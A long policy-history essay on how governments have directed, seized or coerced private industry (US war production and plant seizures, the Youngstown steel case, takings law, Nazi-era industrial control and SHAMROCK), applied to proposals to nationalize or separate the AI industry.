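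Others thought that business had captured the agencies. A wartime report quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization* (2020) said that the administrators came "almost exclusively from the ranks of big business" and had failed small firms. Time's *Bigger Bigger* reported that when the 1946 study appeared, the chairman of the Senate's small business committee objected that large corporations were also getting the patent rights to publicly funded research. Wilson disputes that the war simply merged military and corporate interests, but a review of *Destructive Creation* on the economic history site EH.net finds his evidence inconclusive.

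The two readings are mostly about different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Carmakers had to stop making cars despite business influence inside the Board. Business had much more say over the terms, including who got the contracts, who bore the risk and who kept the patents. A state-linked coalition could rest on a similar bargain, in which the government chooses what the industry does and the favored companies grow larger and richer.

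Military leaders wanted the Board's powers for themselves. In December 1941 the secretaries of war and the navy, with the two chiefs of staff, proposed a priorities committee that would have removed most of the civilians. In May 1942 General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply service, drew up a plan to put the Board and the economy under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nelson rejected it, and neither Roosevelt nor Congress ever agreed to military control. The Army still gained a good deal of control in practice, because the Controlled Materials Plan let the military services divide up their own allotments. A faction that won control of the Board could have directed most of American industry without having to approach any company.

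Outsiders could see far more of the Board's work than of the Manhattan Project's. A Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated it in public and attacked its slowness and its reliance on dollar-a-year men. Companies could appeal to a division inside the Board, whose decisions Nelson never overruled. The government needed only a few test cases in court, partly because most industrialists were willing to cooperate. The president could resort to seizing plants that refused.

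### Taking the controls off

The government began planning to remove the controls in 1943, while production was still near its peak. That December it announced that it would close four aluminum production lines because it no longer needed the metal. Steel output peaked in March 1944 and then fell for lack of orders, so by the end of the war there was much less need for rationing. In January 1944 Roosevelt made private investment and employment a major aim of the transition to peace, and in October Congress created an office to manage the transition.

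Unlike the atomic monopoly, the Second War Powers Act had an expiry date, so keeping the controls required new legislation. Companies that had resented the controls had little reason to help extend them.

Japan surrendered in September 1945 and the Board closed in early November. By February 1946 the government kept only one basic priorities regulation, for breaking bottlenecks, according to *Product & Priorities, Supp.6* (1946), a guide from the Board's successor, the Civilian Production Administration. Some limits on materials and production also survived, along with a priority program for housing. A second successor, the Office of Temporary Controls, was still publishing lists of controls in the spring of 1947.

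The government revived the Controlled Materials Plan during the Korean War. A new agency used it under the Defense Production Act to ration steel, copper and aluminum for defense production from July 1951, Time reported. Civilian producers had to compete for the rest.

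## Taking companies over: plant seizures, the steel case and what nationalizing AI labs would require

A company that defied the War Production Board risked losing control of its plant. The American government has taken over private businesses many times, mostly in wartime and often for only a few weeks or months. It has nearly always given them back. Acting under a statute, it has put hundreds of separately owned companies under one manager within days. In the steel case of 1952, a president who tried to do the same without a statute lost in court.

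### The railroads under one manager

An 1862 law let President Lincoln take over railroads and telegraph lines (TBPN Digest, *a short history of us nationalization and what it means for ai*, 2026), and in August 1916 Congress gave the president a similar wartime power over transport. When the country entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads first tried to coordinate through a committee of executives. But federal law forbade competing railroads to pool their traffic or earnings, and each company wanted to keep profitable freight on its own tracks. By December, loaded cars were jamming the yards around the eastern ports.

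President Wilson proclaimed a takeover on December 26, and it took effect two days later. His Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became director general of a system of several hundred companies. McAdoo could send freight by the shortest route, whoever owned the track, and move locomotives to wherever they were scarce. The ban on pooling was still law, but it no longer kept the railroads apart because one operator ran them all. A government that seized the layers of a separated AI industry could get around a separation statute in the same way.

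Shareholders kept ownership of the railroads under the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The government paid each company a yearly rent based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and had to return the lines within 21 months of the peace. In May, McAdoo removed the railroad presidents from daily operations, but most of the federal managers who replaced them came from the same companies. The rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership after the war, but Congress refused. The companies got their lines back on March 1, 1920, after 26 months of federal control that cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

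### Seizures in the Second World War

Roosevelt and Truman seized private businesses about 50 to 60 times between 1941 and 1946, depending on how one counts orders that covered several companies. Labor disputes led to most of the seizures. The draft law of 1940 let the president take a plant whose owner refused to fill a military order, but it did not mention strikes, so Roosevelt also relied on his own claimed powers as president for the early seizures. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over his veto. The act let him seize plants and mines useful to the war when a strike threatened production, and required him to return them within 60 days after production recovered.

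On June 5, 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, workers at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike over pay. On June 9 Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take possession of the plant, and about 2,500 soldiers cleared the pickets. Draft officials told local boards to reconsider the deferments of men who had stopped work. Most of the strikers were back within days, and the company's managers kept running the plant under an Army officer until the government left on July 2. No statute clearly covered the seizure. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, argued that the president's constitutional and statutory powers together authorized it.

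Sewell Avery, chairman of the mail-order and department-store company Montgomery Ward, refused to extend a union contract when ordered to by the War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes. Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over the company's Chicago properties in April 1944. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out to the street. The government withdrew after two weeks, but the dispute continued, and in December Roosevelt sent the Army to seize Ward properties in seven cities. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the seizure law covered businesses that produced goods, not retailers, which only distributed them. An appeals court reversed him in June. The Army returned the properties in October, before the Supreme Court could hear the case, and the justices dismissed it as moot. Avery ran the company for another decade.

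In a typical seizure, an officer arrived with the president's order, posted a notice at the gate and asked the managers to keep running the plant. When the Interior Department took over most of the country's coal mines in 1943, it appointed mine executives as operating managers for the United States. The owners kept title throughout, and customers might hardly have noticed the change.

Most of these owners wanted production to resume as much as the government did, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a company would act if it objected to what the government wanted to make. A frontier lab that had refused on principle would be more like Montgomery Ward, which the government had to seize twice and held for months the second time, although it wanted something as simple as a union contract.

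### The steel case

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. A federal board had recommended a raise, which the steel companies would not pay unless the government let them increase prices. On April 8, hours before the strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman's directive was Executive Order 10340, and the mills sued, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

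The next day, a judge refused to block the seizure. A government lawyer later argued before another judge that courts could not limit the president's power in an emergency, a position Truman soon disowned. That judge ruled against the government on April 29, but an appeals court let it keep the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully.

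Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to take property had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power here. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize property to deal with strikes and decided against it. Being commander in chief did not allow Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

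Courts today rely more on the concurring opinion of Robert Jackson, who had defended the North American seizure shortly before joining the Court. In it, he sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress wanted.

1. When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate, and his authority is at its greatest.
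2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where events may matter more than legal theory.
3. When the action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no right to interfere.

Jackson thought the steel seizure conflicted with Congress's wishes, because Congress had provided other procedures for labor disputes and Truman had not used them. He also warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

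Truman gave the mills back the same day. The union immediately went on strike for 53 days, so obeying the Court disrupted steel production in the middle of a war. The case is good evidence that one company's lawsuit can undo the seizure of a whole industry. However, the remedy depended on the president's willingness to comply, and it took 55 days, which is fast for a court but more than long enough for a government to copy an AI model. A judge could not easily tell whether the government had deleted every copy.

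The Court did not forbid all seizures. If Congress passes a law allowing the president to take over AI companies, he acts in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest, and the companies are left to dispute the terms of the law and their compensation.

### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This normally means the market value when the property is taken, or a fair rental if the taking is temporary. After World War II, the Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses the government had run temporarily. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had used an Omaha laundry for more than three years, during which its regular customers went elsewhere. The Court held that the owners could claim for the lost trade as well as the use of the building.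 In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), a mining company recovered $2,241.26 for a wage increase the government had imposed while it held the mine.

Both would matter to a frontier lab, whose business customers could switch to a rival within weeks. But compensation generally comes afterward, and the owner usually has to sue for it. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only Congress could authorize a seizure, because only Congress could raise the money to pay for it. The executive has depended less on Congress for that money since 1956, when Congress created a permanent fund that pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote. A faction in the executive could therefore take a company and leave its successors to pay for it.

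It is less clear what the government would owe for a model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights are hard to protect by copyright or patent, so labs rely on trade secrecy (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Musser discusses laws that force companies to publish information, and he stresses that the law is unsettled. In one of his examples, a judge thought that publishing a secret destroyed it completely.

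If officials copied the weights and kept them secret, the government could argue that it had taken very little, because the lab would still have its model and its secret. The lab's claim would be stronger if the copy went to a competitor, since *Monsanto* concerned data that a regulator wanted to use on behalf of a company's rivals. Musser also notes that governments sometimes owe nothing for property they take in an emergency, and a president who had just declared an emergency would raise that point.

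### The seizure laws that remain

Black's opinion named two statutes that allowed seizure in 1952, under conditions that Truman had not met. The requisition power in one of them, the Defense Production Act, has since lapsed. The other, section 18 of the 1948 draft law, is still in force as section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*.

Under section 3816, the president can order a company to deliver goods that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the now-defunct Atomic Energy Commission. This power does not require a war or declared emergency. The company must fill the order before all others. If it refuses or fails to deliver on time, the president may take "immediate possession" of its plant, mine or other facility and run it through any government agency. The government must pay a fair rental, and executives who willfully refuse an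 order can go to prison for up to three years.

In 1973, Congress required the president to notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait 60 days of continuous session, during which either house could veto the order by resolution. Almost any useful order of AI chips would exceed $25 million. The waiting period is probably still binding, but the single-house veto probably isn't, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in another law in 1983.

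The second main power has no such delay but applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* (section 4882 of Title 10), the president can then take a plant if its owner refuses to fill an order or to charge a reasonable price. This covers any plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or could readily be converted to make them. The section does not define "imminent" or require notice to Congress. An older provision in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* lets the president take all or part of a factory whose owner refuses to build ships or war material for the Navy.

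These laws fit chip factories best. Nvidia owns none, so the obvious targets would be Intel's plants and TSMC's plants in Arizona. An American seizure order could not reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

A data center is certainly a "facility" under section 3816, but the law refers to producing "articles or materials", and computing is more naturally a service. Government lawyers could argue that a trained model is an article and that the data center produces it. That argument is weaker under section 4882, which concerns manufacturing plants. The Communications Act of 1934 also lets the president authorize government control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but whether these include data centers is untested.

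Model weights are even harder to take, because neither of the main statutes mentions information. Taking possession of a building would put officials near the weights stored there, but the power to run a plant to fill an order is different from a right to keep the intellectual property of whoever uses the plant.

Separate ownership limits what the government can seize. Section 3816 allows it to take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. If Alphabet refused, the government could take Alphabet's data centers. If a separately owned lab refused, the government could take the lab's offices and any machines it owned, but not the cloud company's data centers, unless the cloud company had also refused an order. This protects the lab less than it seems to, because a cloud company with no objection of its own would probably fill the government's order and give the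 machines the lab had been using to someone else.

### What the proposals ask for

The best-known prediction of a government takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become so important to national security that by 2027 or 2028 the government will run a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares this to the Manhattan Project but doubts that it needs literal nationalization, and imagines something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the labs and the government might form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Such a venture would recombine the layers that a separation law keeps apart.

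Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes this recommendation and discusses how to make such a project safer. The commission's terms were milder than the comparison suggests. It did not ask for shares in any company, but wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and the top defense priority rating for the goods they needed.

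Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more forceful version, in which the government uses the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. The companies would stay private, but the effect would be close to nationalization. She notes that the legality of such a move is contested, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

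Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies from every layer of the AI industry, including Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon and OpenAI. It would start with a pilot project that orders the next generation of AI chips in advance and trains a model on them. If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers would sell it their best chips preferentially, or eventually exclusively, for a set period. Belfield thinks full nationalization "very unlikely", partly because for decades the government has had little experience of running industries.

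He also argues that a partnership would be harder to misuse than a purely national project, because allies and companies would have to know what it was doing and could withdraw if they objected. But he expects the American government to make the final decisions, and the partnership depends on a policy that would make it the only buyer of advanced chips. That policy would remove the main protection against the partnership's strongest member, because a lab that withdrew could not buy those chips.

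The rival forecast is soft nationalization, in which the government relies on reporting duties, security rules, limits on customers, government directors and control over computing, and tries full ownership only as a last resort. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a possible sequence in which the government first gets to see what the labs are building, then sets conditions on training and release, and then brings the labs into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Hard nationalization would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Possible triggers include a model with dangerous new abilities, military dependence on a model, and a Chinese breakthrough.

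Some politicians and executives openly discuss outright government ownership. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review reads as contingency planning. Futurism reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long thought it might be better if a government built AGI, though he considers that unlikely on the current path. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants public ownership because he does not trust "oligarchs" with the technology, much the same worry that leads others to favor separation.

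### What a purchase would cost

Suppose the government bought one company in each layer at market value: Anthropic for the lab, Nvidia for the chipmaker, and Amazon Web Services, without the rest of Amazon, for the cloud. Before Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, reports put its value near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Nvidia first reached $5 trillion in October 2025. Amazon Web Services has no share price of its own, but it made about $40 billion in operating profit in 2024, and valuing it at 25 times that profit gives $1 trillion.

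| Purchase | Rough price | Share of federal spending in fiscal 2025 ($7 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2 trillion | 29% |
| Amazon Web Services | $1 trillion | 14% |
| Nvidia | $5 trillion | 71% |
| All three | $8 trillion | 114% |

The dates differ and the cloud figure is a guess, so the total could easily be wrong by a trillion or two, but it still supports Belfield's estimate that nationalization would cost "trillions". Buying the three companies would cost more than the federal government spends in a year, and about nine times its annual defense spending. A bare majority of the shares would cost around $4 trillion. The government would probably have to borrow the money. At 4%, the interest on $8 trillion would be $320 billion a year, though the government would also own the companies' profits.

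A buyer would also take on Anthropic's debts and contracts. Common Dreams reports that the company has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade, and that about 80% of this, or over $400 billion, cannot be cancelled. A government that also owned the cloud and chip companies would owe some of this money to itself. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the closed labs, says the share sale raised $81.3 billion. The sale also gave Anthropic public shareholders, who would object loudly to a low price.

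Alphabet, which spans all three layers, passed $3 trillion in market value in September 2025. It would have been much cheaper than the three separate companies, although Nvidia accounts for most of the difference. A government short of money might instead choose a smaller chipmaker or a struggling lab, or first lower its target's value through months of investigations and canceled contracts. Courts try to ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, but an owner would struggle to prove that these actions had been part of the plan.

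Seizing a company costs far less than buying it. In 1918 the government rented the railroads for a yearly sum equal to their average operating income over three years. Renting Amazon Web Services on the same formula, using its income from 2022 to 2024, would cost about $29 billion a year, or 0.4% of federal spending. A lab that had been losing money would get almost nothing under this formula, so a court would have to find some other measure. Price is therefore a serious obstacle to owning the AI stack, but not to running it for a year. A minority stake like the one the government took in Intel would cost even less, but it wouldn't let the government direct the company.

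### Whether the staff would stay

A government can seize a lab's offices and computers, but it can't own the researchers. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that coercing one would probably ruin it. Much of what makes a lab good is knowledge that nobody has written down. The most important researchers are often already rich and may care more about the mission than another million dollars, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

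He imagines the government forcing a lab to remove a model's refusals to help with surveillance and weapons. The lab complies, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave, probably starting with safety researchers, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors start to worry about political risk, which makes it harder for the lab to pay for computing, so the government offers guarantees and asks for board seats in return. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors. He says the scenario is invented, but each step is believable.

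The government could try to keep staff by paying more, offering security clearances and prestigious work, or using visas to steer foreign researchers toward favored labs. The draft threat in 1941 was a harsher version of the same approach. In May 1946 Truman went further and asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused. A draft could make AI researchers show up, but it would be hard to tell whether they were doing their best at work that few others understand.

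Replacing them would be difficult too. General Electric could take over Hanford because the reactors were already running, but a frontier lab has to keep inventing. Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard thinks it still has not caught up with the leading labs. A state project would also need strict security. Belfield expects measures such as background checks, windowless rooms and bans on personal phones to hurt recruitment and slow research.

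A company could not easily avoid all this by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use emergency economic powers to stop it from transferring money, equipment or model weights to another country. Its employees could still leave, though probably without the models.

That weakens the objection considerably when a government wants to use an existing model rather than build the next one. By jhallard's own estimate, a model the government obtains stays competitive with the best for about three months and could fall behind what hobbyists run at home within a year. That would be useless to a military planning for the next decade, but a faction that wanted to watch its opponents before an election might need only those three months, plus enough engineers to keep the model running and, if necessary, remove its refusals.

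The labs are also trying to automate their own research, which jhallard admits could undermine his argument. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile, but one with 15 executives supervising automated systems would look much more like an ordinary defense contractor, so a patient government might wait for that automation. Nobody knows how far it will go, and the last few dozen experts may keep their influence indefinitely. If they do not, staff will have less power to refuse even in an industry with many separate owners, because separate ownership does not change how many people each lab needs.

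## German industry under Nazi rule: private ownership and political capture

Truman obeyed the Supreme Court when it ruled against him and gave the steel mills back. German companies lost that kind of protection within weeks of Adolf Hitler becoming chancellor on January 30, 1933. The Reichstag Fire Decree of February 28 suspended the constitution's guarantees of property and free speech, and the Enabling Act of March 24 let the cabinet make laws without parliament. By mid-July the Nazis had outlawed every other party. They later took businesses from Jewish owners but left most of German industry in private hands and used it to rearm. This makes Germany the closest precedent for a faction that is entrenching itself and needs companies it does not own.

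### Aircraft: one owner against the air ministry

Hugo Junkers, an engineer in his seventies, owned an aircraft company and an engine company in Dessau. He had several German competitors, including Heinkel and Dornier, so the industry was only moderately concentrated. Even so, Time's *Frozen Junkers* put the odds at two to one that a passenger on a European airline was flying in one of his planes. It also reported, before the Nazis came to power, that the aircraft company was close to receivership because it could not turn its assets into cash.

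The new air ministry under Hermann Göring wanted Hugo Junkers's patents and factories for a secret air force. Junkers refused, and criminal investigations followed. Afterburner's *Hugo Junkers*, a page on an aviation enthusiasts' site, describes an espionage charge and house arrest, and says he signed over his patents and 51% of the shares in December 1933. Other accounts date the patent transfer to June and the share transfer to October, and some mention treason instead of espionage. The accounts agree that he lost control of his companies within the year. According to The Local's *The German who built planes out of metal* (2015), the government also barred him from Dessau. He died in February 1935, and his widow sold the remaining shares to the state.

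The other aircraft makers did not unite with Junkers against the government, because they wanted orders from the same ministry and had little reason to defend a rival. Once the ministry had the Junkers patents, it could get these companies to build Junkers designs, and several later produced the Ju 88 bomber.

The government could also use the captured company to threaten others. The historian Peter Hayes's 2008 lecture *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* gives the example of Opel, a carmaker owned by General Motors. In 1939 its American managers agreed that Opel would make bomber parts only to prevent a government-authorized takeover by Junkers.

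### Chemicals: a contract that both sides wanted

Germany's leading chemical companies merged in 1925 to form IG Farben. It made nearly all of the country's dyes and most of its synthetic nitrogen, and in 1933 it was the only German company producing gasoline from coal on an industrial scale. The process was a commercial failure. Gasoline from Farben's Leuna plant cost far more than imported gasoline, and the company had considered closing the plant.

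On December 14, 1933, Farben signed a contract to raise Leuna's capacity to 350,000 tonnes a year. In exchange, the government guaranteed a price for ten years that covered production costs plus a 5% return on invested capital. The government paid the difference if the market price was lower, and Farben handed over any earnings above the agreed return. If Farben had refused, it would have lost this support and perhaps the plant, but nobody had to threaten the company, because it had wanted such help since before Hitler took office.

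Brown coal companies were less willing to invest in synthetic fuel. In 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, used a decree to make them finance a new joint company, Brabag. Each mining company kept its own shareholders, but part of its capital now went into a business the government had designed.

Farben also faced the threat of state-backed competition. When it was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibers, five regional companies, partly financed with public money, began competing with it. In 1940 its executives argued for joining the regime's aluminum program in Norway because a state company would otherwise take the market. Farben expected its synthetic rubber to be profitable in the long run, but Hayes thinks that without the fear of losing its monopoly it would not have expanded so fast or agreed to the site at Auschwitz that the state insisted on. It built the Auschwitz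 plant with prisoners from the concentration camp, thousands of whom died.

Farben's monopoly gave it bargaining power in 1933, when the government needed a process that only Farben had. But Farben could also lose that monopoly, especially since state support had helped to build it.

A large company can also divide internally. By 1938 the cost of new plants threatened to exhaust Farben's reserves, and its chairman, Hermann Schmitz, ordered spending cuts. He failed because several division heads cared more about expanding with state support than about the company's overall finances. The chemical and metals company Degussa had the same trouble with its subsidiary Auergesellschaft, which kept spending and borrowing from 1938 to 1945 because its customer, the Defense Ministry, backed the subsidiary's managers. The government already had allies one level below the head of each company, so it did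 not have to win over the head. A ministry could deal in the same way with the cloud division or the AI lab of an integrated company such as Alphabet.

### Compulsory cartels

A cartel is an agreement among separate companies to fix prices, divide up sales or limit output. German courts enforced these agreements, and Germany had more than 2,000 by the mid-1920s. Membership was normally voluntary, so a company that disliked its quota could leave and undercut the others.

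The compulsory cartel law of July 15, 1933, removed that option. The economics minister could now order companies to form a cartel or join an existing one if he thought the economy as a whole required it. He could also bar new companies from a market and stop existing ones from expanding. At first this mostly helped established producers, many of whom wanted protection from price cutting during the Depression. But the same powers were useful to a government that wanted to direct an industry with hundreds of owners. The ministry could deal with one cartel office, whose staff already knew what each member produced and could pass on instructions as quotas. A member that objected could not leave and might need permission to build a new plant.

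In February 1934 another law prepared the way for compulsory trade associations with leaders the government could appoint. In the United States, the War Production Board's industry committees were only supposed to advise.

The cartel law matters for structural separation because it joined companies without changing who owned them. A modern version could put every chipmaker, cloud company and frontier lab into one association whose director the government chooses. The proposed bans on common ownership and shared board members would not clearly forbid this.

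### Steel: a protest that collapsed

Steel was more concentrated than aircraft but had no single dominant company like IG Farben. The largest producer, Vereinigte Stahlwerke (Vestag), made over 40% of Germany's pig iron and crude steel (Donges 2024, *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*). Krupp and a few other Ruhr companies made much of the rest.

The Ruhr companies' dispute with the government was about iron ore. They preferred high-grade ore from Sweden, which an enemy blockade could cut off. Germany had large deposits around Salzgitter, but the ore was low-grade. The industrialist Friedrich Flick testified after the war that smelting such ore took 1.3 to 1.4 tons of coke for each ton of iron, instead of about one. Donges explains in *Economic Rationality and State-Owned Companies in Nazi Germany* that private companies refused to invest in the Salzgitter ore because they thought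 it too risky.

Göring, who by then also ran the Four-Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, met the steelmakers on March 17, 1937. According to the minutes in the German Historical Institute's *Excerpt from the Minutes of a Meeting*, he told them to expand whether or not it made economic sense. He said that if the country needed three times as many blast furnaces, someone would have to build them, and that the state would help only where the companies clearly could not manage alone.

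The companies still held back. On July 15 the government founded its own steel company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to mine the Salzgitter ore and smelt it on site. It forced Vestag and others to sell most of their ore fields there to the Reichswerke.

The steelmakers disagreed about the new works. Vestag's leaders, Albert Vögler and Ernst Poensgen, opposed them because they feared the competition. Hermann Röchling, who owned a steel company in the Saar, enthusiastically supported the plan. Flick thought the government would not change its mind and told his colleagues to build three furnaces of their own and "put up a show". He gave this account at his trial (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VI*), where he had good reason to portray industry as powerless.

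In August, Poensgen prepared a memorandum of protest, but Göring warned the companies that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on executives who opposed him. Several companies declined to sign, and the protest collapsed. Some histories say Göring also offered armaments orders to companies that stayed out of the protest. Donges thinks the companies' own disagreements help explain why the opposition failed. The government also reduced the harm to the Ruhr companies through separate supply agreements that let them keep buying Salzgitter ore.

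Only about five months passed between the March meeting and the end of the protest. Replacing the companies' output took much longer. Salzgitter AG's *History of the Salzgitter plant* dates the first pig iron to October 22, 1939, 27 months after the founding of the Reichswerke and several weeks into the war. In the meantime, the government still depended on the Ruhr's furnaces.

The Ruhr companies could still limit how much ore they took from the Reichswerke, though they could not stop the government from mining it. For two years, until January 1940, they generally took much less than their contracts allowed. They wanted more once the war disrupted shipments from Sweden, and by the summer of 1940 they were exceeding the agreed amounts. In 1942 the regime put Röchling in charge of a new national association that directed the whole steel industry.

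### How free the companies were

Historians disagree about how to describe the choices these companies had. In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue that private property meant more than most scholars assumed. Despite rationing and licensing, companies had "ample scope" to choose what to produce and where to invest. The state generally respected freedom of contract, even for war projects. Instead of giving orders, it offered companies contracts that ranged from price guarantees like Farben's to arrangements for running state-owned factories. Buchheim and Scherner think the regime did this partly because it believed private owners would run their businesses more efficiently.

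Hayes accepts that the regime preferred incentives, but argues that the possibility of force influenced decisions even when nobody used it. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which people feared after 1945 even though no country used them. His best evidence is a memorandum of a meeting in October 1938, where Poensgen and other leaders of heavy industry discussed Göring's latest demand. Göring wanted industry to earn an extra billion marks from exports, and had threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize parts of the economy. The writer, apparently Poensgen, thought expropriation would be unavoidable if the state could call industry's performance unsatisfactory. In 1939 the government did appoint a commissioner for coal, with power to dictate output.

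The state also blocked projects that companies wanted. In early 1939 Degussa asked for permits and materials to build a metallic sodium plant and a hydrogen peroxide plant. The responsible official, a former IG Farben employee, refused until 1942. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to Farben, which the official had favored. Companies had plenty of money to invest, partly because the state capped dividends, but they could not build without steel and workers. A contract is less voluntary if the state can prevent a company from doing anything else.

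Hayes is more convincing than Buchheim and Scherner about large companies, his main subject. The same fear appears in the records of several companies and industries, though some executives may have exaggerated the threat to win over their colleagues. Hayes accepts that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller companies. Schanetzky, in *Big Steel and World War II*, says the question is still controversial and that many recent studies have found less coercion than historians used to assume.

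The two sides agree that companies could bargain over prices and risk, and could sometimes turn down a particular contract, but could not keep the regime from getting the product. The regime could find a competitor, create one, or take the assets it needed. For a rule meant to limit state power, that matters more than whether companies signed each contract voluntarily.

### Whether concentration helped Hitler

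Crane (2020), in *Fascism and Monopoly*, argues that the extreme concentration of German industry before 1933 helped Hitler seize and consolidate power. He finds that big business mostly did not support Hitler until he was chancellor, and he does not claim that it put him in office. In his research slides, he calls concentration a "facilitator", which leaves open whether monopoly capitalism was the root cause, as older Marxist accounts argued.

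On February 20, 1933, in the first weeks of the regime, Hitler and Göring met about two dozen leading businessmen in Berlin and asked them to finance the campaign for the March election. IG Farben alone gave 400,000 marks. Hitler could reach much of German industry in one room, which would have been harder if it had been made up of thousands of small companies.

The episodes in aircraft, chemicals and steel came later, so they are evidence on a related claim, that concentration made industry easier to direct. The chemical industry supports this claim, because one company held the fuel process and the government needed only one contract to make use of it. The aircraft industry does not support it, because Junkers lost control of his companies within a year even though he had several rivals, which the government used to build his planes.

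Steel is harder to interpret. The biggest company led the resistance, and smaller ones weakened it by supporting the plan or staying quiet, so a more divided industry might have given in sooner. But because the industry had a few large companies, Göring had only a few executives to frighten. The cartel law further complicates Crane's argument because it let the government organize fragmented industries. Three episodes from one dictatorship cannot settle whether concentration generally makes an industry easier for a government to control.

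Crane is concerned with how few companies control a market, whereas a separation law would address whether one company owns several layers. AI companies could all obey a separation law, and the industry could still have one dominant chipmaker. If Crane is right, that is a reason to have more competitors within each layer. He is cautious about reform, though, because most of the conduct that concentrated German industry would be illegal under modern antitrust law. Owning several layers also did not protect the Ruhr companies from the government. Vestag had coal mines, ore fields and steel mills, and the government took the ore fields.

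After the war, American occupation officials set out to break up Germany's cartels and large companies because they thought political democracy could not last without economic democracy. Crane's *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* counts only one major success, the breakup of IG Farben, before the program closed in 1949. West Germany stayed democratic with many of its other large companies intact, so concentration alone was not enough to bring back a dictatorship.

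## Secret directives to communications companies: from SHAMROCK to Section 702

The Nazi government joined companies through published decrees and cartels. Since 1945, American intelligence agencies have combined data from separately owned communications companies, for long periods without the public's knowledge. Each company kept its owners, customers and network, and gave one agency copies of messages it carried, without having to deal with the other companies.

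### SHAMROCK: three days in New York

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign traffic after the war, so on August 18, 1945, it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for access. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, reconstructed what happened from the Army's papers.

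An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". The Army's representatives then went to Western Union, where a vice president agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. On August 21 they returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president then agreed, on the same condition. RCA's president was also willing but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

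The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, but the executives seemed willing to go ahead if the attorney general would protect them. The committee found no proof that he ever promised to, but ITT and Western Union had started by September 1 and RCA by October 9. The Army had no order to enforce, so ITT could probably have kept refusing. It gave in partly because the Army could point to a competitor that had agreed, which would have been impossible with a monopoly.

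The executives also feared the telegraph workers' union, which had previously reported smaller violations of the communications rules. According to an Army letter of March 1946, only two or three people at Western Union and RCA knew about the operation.

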